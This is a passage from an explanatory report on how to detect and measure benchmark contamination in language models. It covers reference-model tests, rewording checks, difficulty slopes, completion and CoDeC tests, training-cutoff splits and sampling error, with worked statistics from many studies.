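If the famous problems are easier, they should be easier for other models too. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) builds a statistical test on this idea. It defines a model as contaminated if its score on the suspect benchmark is significantly higher than its score on a reference benchmark would predict, given how other models do on both. This definition is broader than ours because it would include a model whose developer never trained on the items but chose the version that scored best on them. We'll call the amount by which a model's score exceeds the prediction the excess.

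The test has four steps:

1. Score a group of reference models on both benchmarks.
2. Rank the scores on each benchmark and pair them off, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. Fit a smooth curve, H, that converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the suspect one.
3. Use the curve to predict the model's score on the suspect benchmark, and subtract the prediction from its actual score.
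4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the reference models and the items, to see how much the excess could vary by chance.

In symbols:

excess = (score on suspect benchmark) − H(score on reference benchmark)

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the suspect benchmark, but the model scores 72%, an excess of 35 points.

Now suppose that models scoring 45% on the obscure competition average 70% on the famous one. If a model scores 45% and 85%, then 25 points of its 40-point gap come from the famous problems being easier for models in general, and the other 15 are excess. Even that excess could be luck. If each competition supplied 40 problems, and the predicted famous score rises one point for each point on the obscure competition, the 95% margin of error on the excess is about 19 points on either side.

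The result depends on the reference models being clean. If 10 points of their 70% came from memory, a clean model would be expected to score 60%, and our model's true excess would be 25 points. If every model had memorised the famous competition to the same degree, none would show any excess. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that this only makes the test more cautious, which is true when the reference models have memorised the suspect benchmark. Memorising the reference benchmark has the opposite effect. If part of the reference models' 45% came from having seen the obscure problems, a clean model that also scored 45% would be stronger than they are. The prediction of 70% would be too low for it, and the test would count some of its ability as excess.

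Dekoninck and colleagues checked their 20 reference models for contamination by testing each against the rest. They found five cases of excess, of 3 to 8 points each, on newly generated problems, and removed Mistral 7B. They kept Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B, although they thought both were probably contaminated.

The method did well in an experiment where the true inflation was known. Two small models were fine-tuned in many different ways on half of a benchmark, and the other half was used to measure how much the training had inflated the score. The method flagged 98% of the 61 usable models, and its estimates tracked the true inflation closely (r² = 0.94). These models had been deliberately trained on the test items shortly before they were tested, so the method would probably miss more cases of light contamination.

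A poorly chosen reference benchmark can produce a large excess. Phi-2 scored 58.9% on GSM8K, 39.5 points more than predicted from its score on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Its score was only 6 points lower on GSM1K. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the answer format caused the larger gap. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA was multiple choice and required an immediate answer, which puts a small model trained for reasoning at a disadvantage. They consider a gap between two different benchmarks the least serious kind of contamination and the one that needs the most careful interpretation. Comparing famous and obscure competitions also involves a gap of this kind.

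### Rewriting the problems

Rewording a problem keeps the mathematics the same, so difficulty should hardly change. If the score falls anyway, the model was probably relying on the original wording.

Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used this check on *MathConstruct*, a benchmark of 121 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object, such as a matrix with certain properties. They had GPT-4o reword the problems and compared 12 models' scores on the two versions. Eleven models scored about the same on both. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 points higher on the originals, with a margin of error of 3.6 points.

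For a single model, that would be statistically significant. But with 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.4%. A difference of 4.0 ± 3.6 has a p-value of roughly 3%, so it was no longer significant. The correction also makes real effects easier to miss. If o1-mini had been the only model suspected from the start, the same data would have been mild evidence of contamination.

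Seven of the 12 models scored below 8% on the benchmark, so by the limit from the previous section (c ≤ A/h), they could have correctly recalled very few of the problems. The check did not include o1 and o3-mini, the two models with the highest scores.

Rewording also misses memorization that carries over to the new wording. Training on reworded equivalents can raise accuracy on the originals, and a model that has learned a solution this way will do well on both versions. Dekoninck and colleagues measured excess accuracy on GSM8K for models that the rewording test had caught. The excess was on average 2.28 times as large when they compared against new problems of the same kind as when they compared against reworded ones. Rewording therefore picked up less than half of the inflation in these models.

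Changing the numbers as well stops a model from succeeding by remembering the answer, but it may also make the arithmetic harder. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces this problem by counting logical errors separately from calculation errors. When the researchers put new numbers into GSM8K problems, the rate of logical errors rose by 6 points for Google's Gemma 2 2B, 4 points for Mistral 7B, and about 1 point for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. It fell by 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini. Contamination is unlikely to explain an improvement on altered problems, so these two decreases show roughly how large a gap chance and small differences in difficulty can produce. An increase of 1 or 2 points is therefore weak evidence of contamination.

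Whether a model can reason before answering also affects the comparison. In *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* (2025), Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B did much better on GSM8K than on a revised version when told to skip their reasoning, but not when they could reason normally. Lan and colleagues saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math. A rewriting test that lets a strong model reason may therefore show no gap even when the model has seen the items. That result would correctly indicate that the score is not inflated, but it would not prove that the training data did not contain the items.

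### The difficulty slope

Memorization helps a model most on problems it couldn't otherwise solve, so contamination should make accuracy fall more slowly as problems get harder. The rate of this fall is called the difficulty slope.

Split a benchmark into easy items, with clean accuracy a_E, and hard items, with clean accuracy a_H. If the recalled share *c* and the recall accuracy *h* are the same for both groups, the formula for observed accuracy gives:

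A_E = (1 − c)a_E + c·h

A_H = (1 − c)a_H + c·h

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c·h:

A_E − A_H = (1 − c)(a_E − a_H)

Recall shrinks the gap between easy and hard items by the factor 1 − c. For clean accuracies of 90% and 20% and a recall accuracy of 95%, the effect looks like this:

| Recalled share (c) | Easy items | Hard items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
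| 40% | 92% | 50% | 42 points |
| 80% | 94% | 80% | 14 points |

A reader who knows the gap in accuracy between easy and hard items without contamination can estimate the share of items the model recalled. If the gap is 70 points on a clean reference benchmark and 14 on the suspect one, the recalled share is 1 − 14/70 = 80%. If the model gets 95% of recalled items right and 94% of the easy items right overall, its clean accuracy on the easy items is (0.94 − 0.8 × 0.95)/0.2 = 90%. Greenblatt used this idea to interpret Claude Opus 4.5's flat solve rate on well-known contests.

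Computer-generated problems show how accuracy falls with difficulty when there is no contamination. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that produces random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, and tested the Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 of each length. Accuracy declined gradually with length when the models' standard chat format was used. Without that format, accuracy rose to a peak at three steps before declining, so the decline can be uneven even without contamination.

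A flat slope can have other causes. A model that solves almost everything will have a flat slope because its accuracy on hard items is already close to 100%. Bad difficulty ratings also flatten the slope. Suppose a model recalls nothing, but a quarter of the items in each group belong in the other one. Accuracy on the "easy" group falls to 72.5% and on the "hard" group rises to 37.5%. The gap halves to 35 points, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model recalls half the items. Average accuracy distinguishes the two cases, because misrated items leave it at 55%, while recalling half the items would have raised it to 75%.

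Scores can also fall fairly steeply with difficulty despite memory if the model recalls a smaller share of the hard items, which seems likely when hard problems have longer solutions. With a recalled share of 80% on easy items and 30% on hard ones, the scores are 94% and 42.5%. The gap of 51.5 points suggests a recalled share of only 26%, even though memory has more than doubled the score on hard items. A flat slope is good evidence of recall when the same difficulty ratings produce a clear slope on unseen items, as they did in Greenblatt's new set. A normal-looking slope is much weaker evidence that the model recalls nothing.

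### Testing memory directly

Finishing a half-quoted problem takes no mathematical skill, so the completion test that Wu and colleagues ran on MATH-500 is largely unaffected by how hard the problems are. They ran it on several other benchmarks too. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing its first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
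|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |

Comparing Qwen with Llama helps account for problems whose endings are easy to guess. When given 80% of the text, Qwen completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed 3.

Minerva Math dates from 2022, so its 272 problems had been public for longer than those of AIME 2024, but Qwen could complete only 1 of them.

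If the model in the invented example could complete the text of many famous problems and none of the obscure ones, that would be strong evidence that it had trained on the famous ones. It would not show how much of the 40-point gap came from memory, since a model can memorize a question without memorizing its answer. Failing to complete any of the problems wouldn't rule out contamination either, since a model that trained on translations or paraphrases may be unable to reproduce the original wording.

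Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe a test called CoDeC that doesn't depend on exact reproduction. It compares the probability a model assigns to an item alone with the probability it assigns to the same item after another item from the same dataset. The added example usually raises the probability when the dataset is unfamiliar, because it shows the style and format. If the model was trained on the dataset, the example adds nothing new and may even disrupt recall of the text. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items that become less probable after the example.

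Zawalski and colleagues tested the method on models whose training data is public. In 99.9% of random pairings, a dataset that a model had trained on scored higher than one that it hadn't, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods. About 100 items are enough for a stable score. They suggest treating scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so they also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

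The 99.9% figure may overstate how well the method works. The datasets in the "seen" group were mostly pieces of large training collections, while those in the "unseen" group were newer material such as recent benchmarks and news. The groups therefore differ in much more than whether the model had seen them, and Braun's objection to mismatched sets applies. In a more persuasive second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four models on datasets of both kinds, and the score for the dataset used in fine-tuning rose above 90% every time.

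Zawalski and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions got a high CoDeC score on other MMLU questions it had never seen. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a type of question, which is broader than contamination. As they acknowledge, a high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data. They applied the test to more than 40 recent models. Most scored well below the warning level, and the largest models generally scored very low.

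Both tests need more than a list of scores. CoDeC needs the probability a model assigns to each token, which many commercial developers don't provide. The completion test needs a model that will continue a text when asked, and chat models often answer the unfinished question instead.

Braun's own detector, which analyzes a model's internal activity, gave inconclusive results on every model Braun tested, all of which other researchers had contaminated on purpose. One result initially looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075. But the detector corrects for differences in wording between the two sets of items, and the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in that correction.

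### Memory tests on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, are harder to test for contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* describes deliberately contaminating models and then checking them with ten detectors, including the completion test.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 clean examples plus half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Its average accuracy on the six was 47.2%, which was 8.8 points higher than the 38.4% of a version trained on only the clean examples. They then measured how often each detector gave a higher score to a question the model had seen than to one it hadn't. Guessing would score 50%. The best detector, which needs a second model trained on similar data, scored 89%, and the completion test scored 53%.

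The researchers next trained the contaminated model on clean problems with reinforcement learning. After 156 steps, far fewer than developers normally use, the best detector dropped to 72%, and a simpler one based on the probability of the model's answers dropped from 75% to 51%. But most of the accuracy gain from contamination remained. The contaminated model still scored 45.6% after a round of reinforcement learning, while a clean model with the same further training scored 40.5%.

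In another experiment, researchers trained four models that could already reason well on only test questions with worked solutions. The models' average accuracy rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. The ten detectors averaged between 46% and 66% on these models, and most were close to guessing.

One reason is that outsiders don't have the worked solutions the model trained on, so they can only examine what it writes. The models also became more confident on the half of the questions they had not seen, so part of the gain may be real improvement on that type of problem. That improvement would still count as a contamination gain, but it leaves less evidence for a detector that looks for memorized items.

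The study tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and didn't try CoDeC or ConStat. ConStat may hold up better because it uses scores, and the score gain persisted, but any real improvement on similar problems would also raise the reference score and shrink the excess. For reasoning models, a memory test that finds no contamination is very weak evidence that the training data was clean.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
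|---|---|---|
| Matched new items (GSM1K) | That a model does worse on equally hard problems it hasn't seen, and by how many points | Whether the cause is contamination, practice on similar problems, or a small mismatch in difficulty |
| Reference models (ConStat) | How far a model's score exceeds what other models' results predict | Any inflation that the reference models share, or whether an excess comes from the answer format |
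| Reworded items | That a model depends on the original wording | That a model is clean, since memories of the solution can survive rewording |
| Items with new numbers | That a model does worse when a remembered answer no longer works | Small effects, since gaps of a point or two also arise without contamination |
| Difficulty slope | Roughly what share of items a model recalls, if the same ratings give a clear slope on unseen items | Anything when the model solves nearly every item, or when it recalls easy and hard items at very different rates |
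| Completion test | That particular questions were in the training data | How many points memory added, or that a model is clean |
| CoDeC | That a dataset, or something very like it, was probably in the training data | Whether the test items themselves were there, or how much they raised the score |

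## What do comparisons of items from before and after the training cutoff show?

A model normally hasn't seen problems published after its training cutoff, so researchers split a benchmark at that date and compare the model's accuracy on the two parts. If it does worse on the newer items, they often conclude that it remembered some of the older ones. Annual competitions suit this method because style and intended difficulty vary much less between years of the same competition than between a famous competition and an obscure one.

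A drop in accuracy on items from after the cutoff may reflect both contamination of the older items and a difference in difficulty. Attributing the whole drop to contamination assumes that the model would find both sets equally hard if it had seen neither in training.

The comparison also assumes that the cutoff date is right. OpenAI has acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its stated cutoff. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a developer may have private access to material before its public release. In both cases, the model has seen some of the items counted as unseen, so the measured drop in accuracy is too small.

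Reused problems have the same effect. The *MathArena* (2025) team, which tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, found 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online in similar form, but only 1 of the 30 from that year's HMMT. Most of these problems were easy, and the team thinks they had little effect on the results.

### Falls that look like contamination

*To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, was an early large study of this kind. It came after an informal test in which GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and 0 of 10 recent ones. They tested GPT-4 and other models on problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. They estimated the models' exposure to each problem by counting how often its name or number appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code.

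Among problems from before its September 2021 cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those with more mentions, even after allowing for difficulty, but there was no significant relationship among later problems. A rise in difficulty would lower scores on new problems, but it wouldn't explain why mentions mattered only for the old ones. The researchers also found no significant change in the mix of topics or difficulty ratings. The Codeforces results are more useful than the Project Euler results because GPT-4 solved none of the 73 newer Project Euler problems, so no relationship with mentions could have appeared there.

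The MathArena team compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using the human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. For example, if scores of 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025 both put a contestant in the top tenth, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should score about 60% in 2024. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on AIME 2024, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored nearly 60 points higher. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, which is less prominent and so probably less common in training data.

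The human results are a good guide to overall difficulty, but models and people can find different problems hard. Every model also answered the same two sets of problems, so if AIME 2025 included a few that are unusually hard for models, most models would beat the expectation for 2024. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. That can't explain why QwQ's gap was so much larger than the others'. Contamination is a good explanation for QwQ, especially since another Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Math, could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 problems word for word and none from 2025.

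Forecasting questions show a similar pattern. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events from Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on such questions. Of the 208 questions in the main set, some had resolved before a given model's cutoff and some after it. All 11 models with questions on both sides did better on those that had resolved before their cutoff, by 5 to 26 points. These are four of them:

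| Model | Resolved before cutoff | Resolved after cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.8% of 27 | 51.4% of 181 | 26 points |
| Gemini Pro | 74.7% of 91 | 54.5% of 112 | 20 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% of 155 | 50.0% of 50 | 15 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 63.0% of 27 | 58.0% of 181 | 5 points |

With only 27 questions before the cutoff, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's difference runs from about 9 to 44 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini's difference could easily be due to chance. But all 11 differences are in the same direction, and the average stayed at about 17 points when Douven moved every cutoff a month earlier or later.

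Here the model may have learned the outcome rather than the question. A news report can give an election result without mentioning the test question about it, so this kind of leak is broader than contamination as we define it.

Even a vague memory can improve a forecast a lot. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Without any memory of an event that happened, a model might give it a 40% chance and score 0.6² = 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09.

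### Knowledge that goes stale

The training data of a model with a September 2024 cutoff covers the politics of that autumn in detail and contains almost nothing about 2026. The model should therefore forecast events in October 2024 better than events in 2026, even if neither outcome was in its training data. Many of the post-cutoff questions in Douven's split resolved a year or more after the models' cutoffs, so some of the difference of 5 to 26 points may come from outdated training data.

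Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, isolated this effect. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, then split each model's questions into an earlier half and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, although none could have seen any of the outcomes. A researcher who mistook the dividing date for the cutoff would have suspected contamination in all four.

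Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores and dates alone can't separate leaked outcomes from recent knowledge, however many questions there are. A researcher can see how well the model did on questions from before the cutoff, but not how well it would have done without any leak. The same scores could come from a model with no leak or from one whose correct answers were all due to a leak.

They propose bringing in outside information, and their two main methods work as follows.

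A sharp drop in accuracy exactly at the training cutoff is probably caused by leaked outcomes, because a model can remember outcomes only from before that date, while knowledge goes stale gradually. The drop will be smaller than the leak's true effect if the press had already treated a later outcome as settled before the cutoff, or if news takes time to reach the training data.

The other way to separate the leak from the effect of time is to use a comparison model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the suspect model scores 70% on the earlier questions and 55% on the later ones, while the comparison model scores 60% and 52%. The comparison model's 8-point fall estimates the effect of time, which leaves 7 points of the suspect model's 15-point fall for the leak. This works only if time affects both models equally. If the comparison model is weak and makes little use of recent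 knowledge, its score will hardly fall, and the estimate for the leak will be too large.

When Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models, they found that one model's accuracy dropped at its training cutoff. Five other models did better on the earlier questions, but the researchers found no significant leak at the dates they tested.

*WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, uses a stricter split. It leaves out any question that opened before a model's cutoff, even if it resolved later, because the training data could contain clues about the outcome.

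Contest mathematics doesn't go out of date in this way, so stale knowledge is a smaller worry for AIME than for forecasts. Changes in difficulty matter more for AIME.

### When accuracy doesn't fall

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) show how much the result can depend on how researchers write the questions. They had a language model, o4-mini, write 1,643 questions from theorems in mathematics and physics papers posted on the research-paper site arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. They then tested eight models with training cutoffs inside that period. Accuracy was on average 2.19 points higher on questions from after the cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78.

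They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by deleting terms from the abstracts of the same kind of papers. This time accuracy usually fell after the cutoff. They also tried rewording questions that had shown a fall:

| Questions | Change in accuracy after the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Written by a model from arXiv papers | 2.2 points higher on average |
| Blanks in abstracts, new set of papers | 0.7 to 2.3 points lower |
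| Blanks in abstracts, papers from an earlier benchmark | 3.5 to 5.3 points lower |
| Wikipedia news events, original wording | 1.0 to 7.6 points lower |
| Wikipedia news events, reworded | From 5.0 points lower to 2.8 points higher |

In a similar test on 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on the newer problems in their original form. The drop was no longer clear after o4-mini reworded the problems without changing which programs solved them.

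It is not surprising that accuracy didn't fall on the model-written questions, because training on a paper is different from training on a question later written about it, and answering these questions took more than five steps of reasoning. To check this, the researchers took 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2 7B and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for model-written ones. So a benchmark can show no fall even when its source material was in the training data, and the paper warns against taking the lack of a fall to mean there was no contamination.

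The 2.19-point rise is harder to explain, but the researchers suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the questions easier. If so, differences in difficulty can change accuracy by about as much as the drop of 0.7 to 2.3 points on the new abstracts. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval, because the calculation treats the eight models' results as independent even though the models answered the same questions.

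The LiveCodeBench result is evidence of contamination because the fall in accuracy on newer problems disappeared when both groups were reworded. If the newer problems were simply harder, the fall should have remained, since the solutions hadn't changed. This suggests that the models were relying on familiar wording. In the Wikipedia results, rewording only reduced GPT-4o mini's fall from 7.6 points to 5.0, so something other than wording may explain most of it, such as knowledge of the events themselves.

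Some studies that report no fall wouldn't easily have detected one. *InteractBench* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on programming contest problems. It calculated average accuracy on all problems from a given year onward, then moved the starting year forward to look for a sudden drop. It found only gradual changes, but averaging over all later years smooths out a drop. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from each year from 2020 to 2023 and 30% of those from 2024 and 2025, with equal numbers of problems each year. As the starting year moves from 2020 to 2024, the average declines gradually, from 50% to 48%, 45%, 40% and 30%, even though accuracy on each year's problems fell by 30 points between 2023 and 2024.

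*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports accuracy by year and finds no consistent decline on recent exams for doctors and dentists. In several cases, models did about as well on the 2025 exams as on those from 2020 to 2024. If the exams stayed equally difficult, this is evidence against a large gain from contamination.

A small difference in accuracy before and after the training cutoff can hide a larger effect of contamination. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), a system built on GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% on periods it might have seen and 72.8% on later ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.3 points lower to 8.5 points higher on the earlier periods. The paper warns that this interval doesn't bound the effect of contamination, because the two groups also differ in the number of papers they cover and perhaps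 in difficulty.

### ProofBench and its six olympiads

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, 145 proof problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025. Human experts marked each model's proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.73 on 116 problems from before its training cutoff and 1.72 on 29 later ones, a difference of 1.01 points, or 14.4% of the scale. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.44 points higher on the earlier problems, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.40 higher.

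The results vary a lot between contests. A positive number means that the model did better on the older problems:

| Contest | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific olympiad (APMO) | −0.93 | −0.53 | +0.93 |
| European Girls' olympiad (EGMO) | −1.46 | +2.12 | +0.91 |
| International olympiad (IMO) | +1.25 | +0.72 | +0.75 |
| Putnam | +0.33 | No later problems | −0.79 |
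| US team selection test | +0.42 | +0.92 | −0.42 |
| US olympiad (USAMO) | −0.28 | +0.44 | +1.11 |

Part of Gemini's overall gap comes from the mix of contests. Its older set contains 36 Putnam problems, while its newer set has none. Gemini averaged 3.19 on the Putnam problems, its best result among the older problems. Without them, its average on the older set is about 2.52 and the gap shrinks to 0.80.

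The EGMO accounts for much of the rest of the gap. Gemini averaged 1.00 on the six problems from 2025, which neither model could have seen. o3 averaged 5.17 on the same six, its best result in any contest, so the problems can't have been hard for every model. Gemini's low score is therefore better evidence of how it handled those six problems than of anything about the other five contests. If the EGMO is left out too, the gap is about 0.45.

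Contamination could still have contributed, since Gemini scored lower on the newer problems in four of the five contests that allow a comparison. But the reversals for o3 show that the difference between one year's problems and another's can be larger than the overall effect Ma and colleagues were trying to measure.

### Does an unfinished answer rule out contamination?

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation*, tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. They stopped each answer at 10,000 tokens, and many answers hit this limit while the model was still reasoning.

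| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.5% | 36.7% |
| Share of answers finished | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy when finished | 90.3% | 100% (11 of 11) |
| Accuracy when unfinished | 6.6% | 0% (0 of 19) |

The researchers argue that the model reasons as well as before when it finishes, but that it finishes less often on the 2025 problems because they are harder or less familiar. They conclude that memorization isn't the main cause of the gap.

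The figures don't support that conclusion, because memory could be what helps the model finish. A model that remembers how a solution goes can follow it to the end, while one that has to find its own way may run out of tokens. Suppose the model would finish 36.7% of the older problems unaided, the same share as in 2025, but it remembers 40% of them and always finishes those. It would then finish

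0.40 + 0.60 × 0.367 ≈ 62%

of the older problems, which is the share they observed. Looking only at finished answers then hides the contamination gain, because an answer that memory helped the model finish counts as a finished answer like any other.

The figures don't show that the model remembered 40% of the problems, because harder problems in 2025 would produce the same result. The model's settings may also have contributed to the unfinished answers. The researchers had the model always choose the most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition.

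The researchers attribute the 6.6% accuracy on unfinished older answers to partial memory of the answers, and note that it disappears in 2025. But if the true rate were still 6.6%, a model would miss all 19 unfinished problems about 27% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time could also easily get 11 out of 11 correct.

### How much could be chance?

The standard error of an accuracy score, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

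√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the accuracy and N is the number of problems. With 30 problems and an accuracy of 50%, this is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points. Asking the model each question several times, as the MathArena team does, reduces the randomness in its answers but not the luck of which 30 problems the organisers set.

Comparing two contests adds the uncertainty of both. For accuracies near 50%, the figures are:

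| Problems on each side of the cutoff | Standard error of each score | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 points | ±25 points |
| 100 | 5 points | ±14 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | ±7 points |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so for a single model of middling accuracy, a gap of 10 to 20 points between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 is within the range of chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point drop, a researcher would need about 400 problems from each side of the training cutoff. Collecting 400 new AIME problems would take about 13 years.

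Oladri and colleagues found that accuracy was 22 points lower on 30 newer problems than on 200 older ones. The 95% interval for this drop is about 3 to 40 points, mainly because there were so few newer problems. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

### Reading the split in the invented example

Suppose the model's 85% on the famous competition comes from 200 problems set before its cutoff, and it scores 70% on the 30 problems set afterward. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about −2 to 32 points. Even if the drop were exactly 15 points, the contamination gain would depend on how hard the new problems are for the model compared with the old ones. If they are equally hard, the gain is 15 points. If the new problems are 15 points harder, the gain is zero, and if they are 10 points easier, it is 25.

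Now suppose the model scores 85% on both sets. The new problems might be 10 points easier, which would hide a 10-point gain from seeing the old problems in training. Some of the new problems might also have been online before the cutoff in another form. The margin of error is about 14 points, so chance alone could also hide a 10-point gain.

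## What do such comparisons say about a model's underlying capability?

Suppose a researcher removed every effect of contamination from the invented example and found a clean accuracy of 75% on the famous competition and 45% on the obscure one. Clean accuracy also depends on how much the model has trained on that style of problem and how familiar it is with the notation and answer format, so neither figure would measure mathematical skill alone. If training on similar problems raised accuracy by 15 points on the famous competition and unfamiliarity lowered it by 10 on the obscure one, adjusting for both would give 60% and 55%, a difference of only 5 points.

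### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of about three-quarters of CodeForces items and exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data. To see how such material affects a model's scores, they then split a benchmark in two, trained Olmo 3 7B on one half with worked solutions from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves.

Accuracy on the untrained half estimates clean accuracy, because the model never saw those items. Any rise in accuracy on that half comes from training on the same type of problem. The difference in accuracy between the two halves estimates the contamination gain.

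| Training material | Before training | Untrained half | Trained half | Effect of practice | Contamination gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.3% | 87.9% | +21.3 | +0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 43.4% | 48.4% | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 36.2% | 39.2% | −0.7 | +3.0 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 48.8% | 63.0% | +2.4 | +14.2 |
| MBPP, equivalents | 46.4% | 53.6% | 55.1% | +7.2 | +1.5 |

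The researchers used only the 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning problems. Each mystery was written from a computer-generated tree of clues. Nearly all of the gain on these mysteries came from practice, and training on new stories built from the same trees worked as well as training on exact copies. Yet the model got no better at TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, scoring 28.3% before the training and 27.7% after. A researcher who tested only the mysteries left out of training would have measured clean accuracy correctly, at about 87%, but could easily have mistaken the result for a general improvement in reasoning.

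Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning improvement that extends to similar items but no further. Their evidence that it goes no further is uneven. They used ARC-Challenge as the related benchmark for ZebraLogic, but grade-school science has little in common with logic puzzles, so a flat score there is weak evidence. TrueDetective may be too hard for Olmo 3 to show a modest improvement. In one clear exception, the model's score on HumanEval rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on MBPP equivalents, perhaps because that material was varied enough to teach some programming.

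The smaller effects on MBPP are uncertain too. Before any training, the model already scored about 6 points higher on the half that the researchers held out than on the other half. The 2.4-point effect of practice could therefore be zero.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by reworded MuSR mysteries. The clean model scored 50.0%. The contaminated model scored 66.4% on the mysteries whose rewordings it had seen and 54.4% on the others, so most of the gain on the mysteries it had seen came from contamination. The 4.4-point effect of practice amounts to five or six mysteries out of 125, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3. The contaminated Qwen3 did slightly worse than the clean one on the mysteries whose rewordings it had not seen.

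The dose may be unrealistically high. The researchers based it on an estimate that 4 in every 10,000 training texts are equivalent to any given MBPP item. MBPP's test set has 257 items, so about a tenth of Olmo 3's training data would have to be MBPP equivalents, unless many texts match several items at once.

The same study also has some evidence that contamination isn't the main reason scores improve. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference tuning and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers found copies of the puzzles in the reinforcement learning data but none in the preference-tuning data. Even if the copies caused all of the last rise, they would account for 4.5 of the 14.9 points gained. Spiesberger and colleagues describe benchmark gains as confounded and warn against calling them illusory.

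They also discuss an objection to worrying about shallow generalization. A developer could try to include every common task in the training data, and a model that had practised all of them would be useful however it learned them. They reply that developers who do this should say so openly, and that nobody knows whether even a model trained on every familiar task could handle new ones.

### Giving every model the same practice

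Practice can also change which models look best. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but no later stage. They wanted to know whether newer models beat older ones that had used the same amount of computing power. For each benchmark, they fitted this equation to the models' accuracy:

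A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

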